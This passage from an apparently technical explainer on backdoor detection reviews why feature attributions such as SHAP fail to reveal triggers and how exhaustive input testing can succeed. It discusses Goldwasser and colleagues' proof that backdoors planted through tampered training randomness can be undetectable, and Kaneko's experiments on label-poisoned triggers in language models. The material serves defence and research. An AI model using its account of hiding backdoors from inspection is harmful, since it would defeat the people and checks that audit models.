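These are worst cases, and a typical trained network might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image data sets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and tested whether the size of its contribution predicted how much the output varied, and whether the sign predicted the direction of the change. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

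The gradient has an advantage here because the question is local. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient correctly identifies sensitivity to sufficiently small changes. This guarantee doesn't cover a trigger that requires a larger change, such as the one in the worked ReLU network.

The theorems also don't rule out every use of contributions in a trigger search. If a feature does not interact with the others, its SHAP or Integrated Gradients contribution equals exactly the change in score when the analyst resets it to a single reference value. The theorems concern other values near the record. They also apply to conclusions drawn from one record's contributions, while Høyheim and colleagues compare thousands of records and inspect their original values. The extra information can help, but it has no comparable guarantee.

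A direct test avoids the problem by changing the feature and running the model again. Suppose the score is 0 at the starting value and the analyst wants to know whether it reaches at least ε anywhere within a range of length δ. If the score never changes faster than L per unit of the feature, a peak of height ε inside the range is at least 2ε/L wide. Each randomly chosen value then has a probability of at least 2ε/(Lδ) of falling on the peak. Bilodeau and colleagues give the detection rate after n runs as

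1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 10, δ = 1 and ε = 1, 20 runs give a detection rate of 98.8% and no false alarms. A very narrow peak would require more runs, and the analyst may not know L.

For a TTL, the analyst can avoid this uncertainty by trying every value, of which there are at most 256. Testing them all on 200 known attacks takes 51,200 runs. Testing every pair of TTL_min and TTL_max takes about 6.6 million, which is still feasible for a small detector. Exhaustive testing soon becomes impossible as features are added, since eight features with 256 values each have about 18 quintillion combinations. Contributions remain useful for choosing which combinations to test.

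*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that it is better to attribute the output to groups of features. It proves that per-feature contributions can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. For the eight-feature trigger, a group contribution of 8 would describe the backdoor better than eight separate contributions of 1, but the analyst would first have to find the group.

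In addition, someone who controls training can produce a model whose explanations mislead.

### Backdoors that no efficient method can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. They consider a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it change the decision on any application by altering the application slightly. The bank wants to know whether the model has a backdoor.

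The guarantees depend on the bank's access to the model:

| The bank can | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Only submit inputs and read outputs | Any classifier | One-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
| Examine the weights and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine features | Certain problems about finding short vectors in lattices are hard |
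| Examine the weights and training data | Certain random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | A problem about finding a hidden pattern in random data is hard |

If the bank can only query the model, no efficient algorithm without the key can find any input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. This result doesn't apply to an analyst who calculates contributions from the weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide this backdoor from someone who can read the model's code.

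The guarantees for full access do cover contributions. The training company uses the prescribed algorithm and data but tampers with the random numbers that determine the hidden layer. No efficient algorithm can distinguish the result from an honestly trained model without also solving the underlying mathematical problem. This includes any practical method of calculating contributions, so contributions calculated from the model and training data alone cannot reveal the backdoor.

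An analyst who has triggered inputs has a better chance of finding the trigger. In these constructions, the company activates the backdoor by adding the same secret key to each input it wants to trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues note that anyone who has seen one triggered input can activate the backdoor on others. The guarantee therefore does not rule out finding the trigger in live traffic after an attacker has used it.

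The constructions also use random features for their hidden layers, and training adjusts only the output weights. In most practical networks, however, including the detector in the TTL experiments, training adjusts every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether this kind of backdoor can survive such training.

Ordinary data poisoning leaves the defender more evidence, because the triggered records and any false labels are in the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues consider data poisoning unlikely to be undetectable in their sense, because existing defences can find traces of it inside the network.

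Kaneko gives a theoretical reason why poisoned labels cannot provide the same protection as cryptography. A training procedure that plants a trigger from labelled examples can also be used to learn which inputs contain the trigger. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure. If no efficient procedure can learn the trigger's rule, the attacker cannot plant the trigger through labels either.

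In one of Kaneko's experiments, four language models received lists of 16 numbers. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the list, the attacker's models distinguished triggered from untriggered lists with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85–93%. When the trigger combined all 16 numbers with secret weights, both groups stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing.

Kaneko's result is about reconstructing a trigger, not detecting whether a model has one. The defender must already have representative examples with and without the trigger, and obtaining them may be the hardest part. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who optimise the training inputs themselves, as some clean-label attackers do.

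For a model trained by an untrusted company, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training process instead of searching the finished model. The company could provide a mathematical proof that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. The customer would also have to supply the random numbers used in training or verify how the company generated them. Such proofs require much more computation than training alone, and they work only if the customer can specify the algorithm, which a customer who relies on the company's expertise to design the model cannot do.
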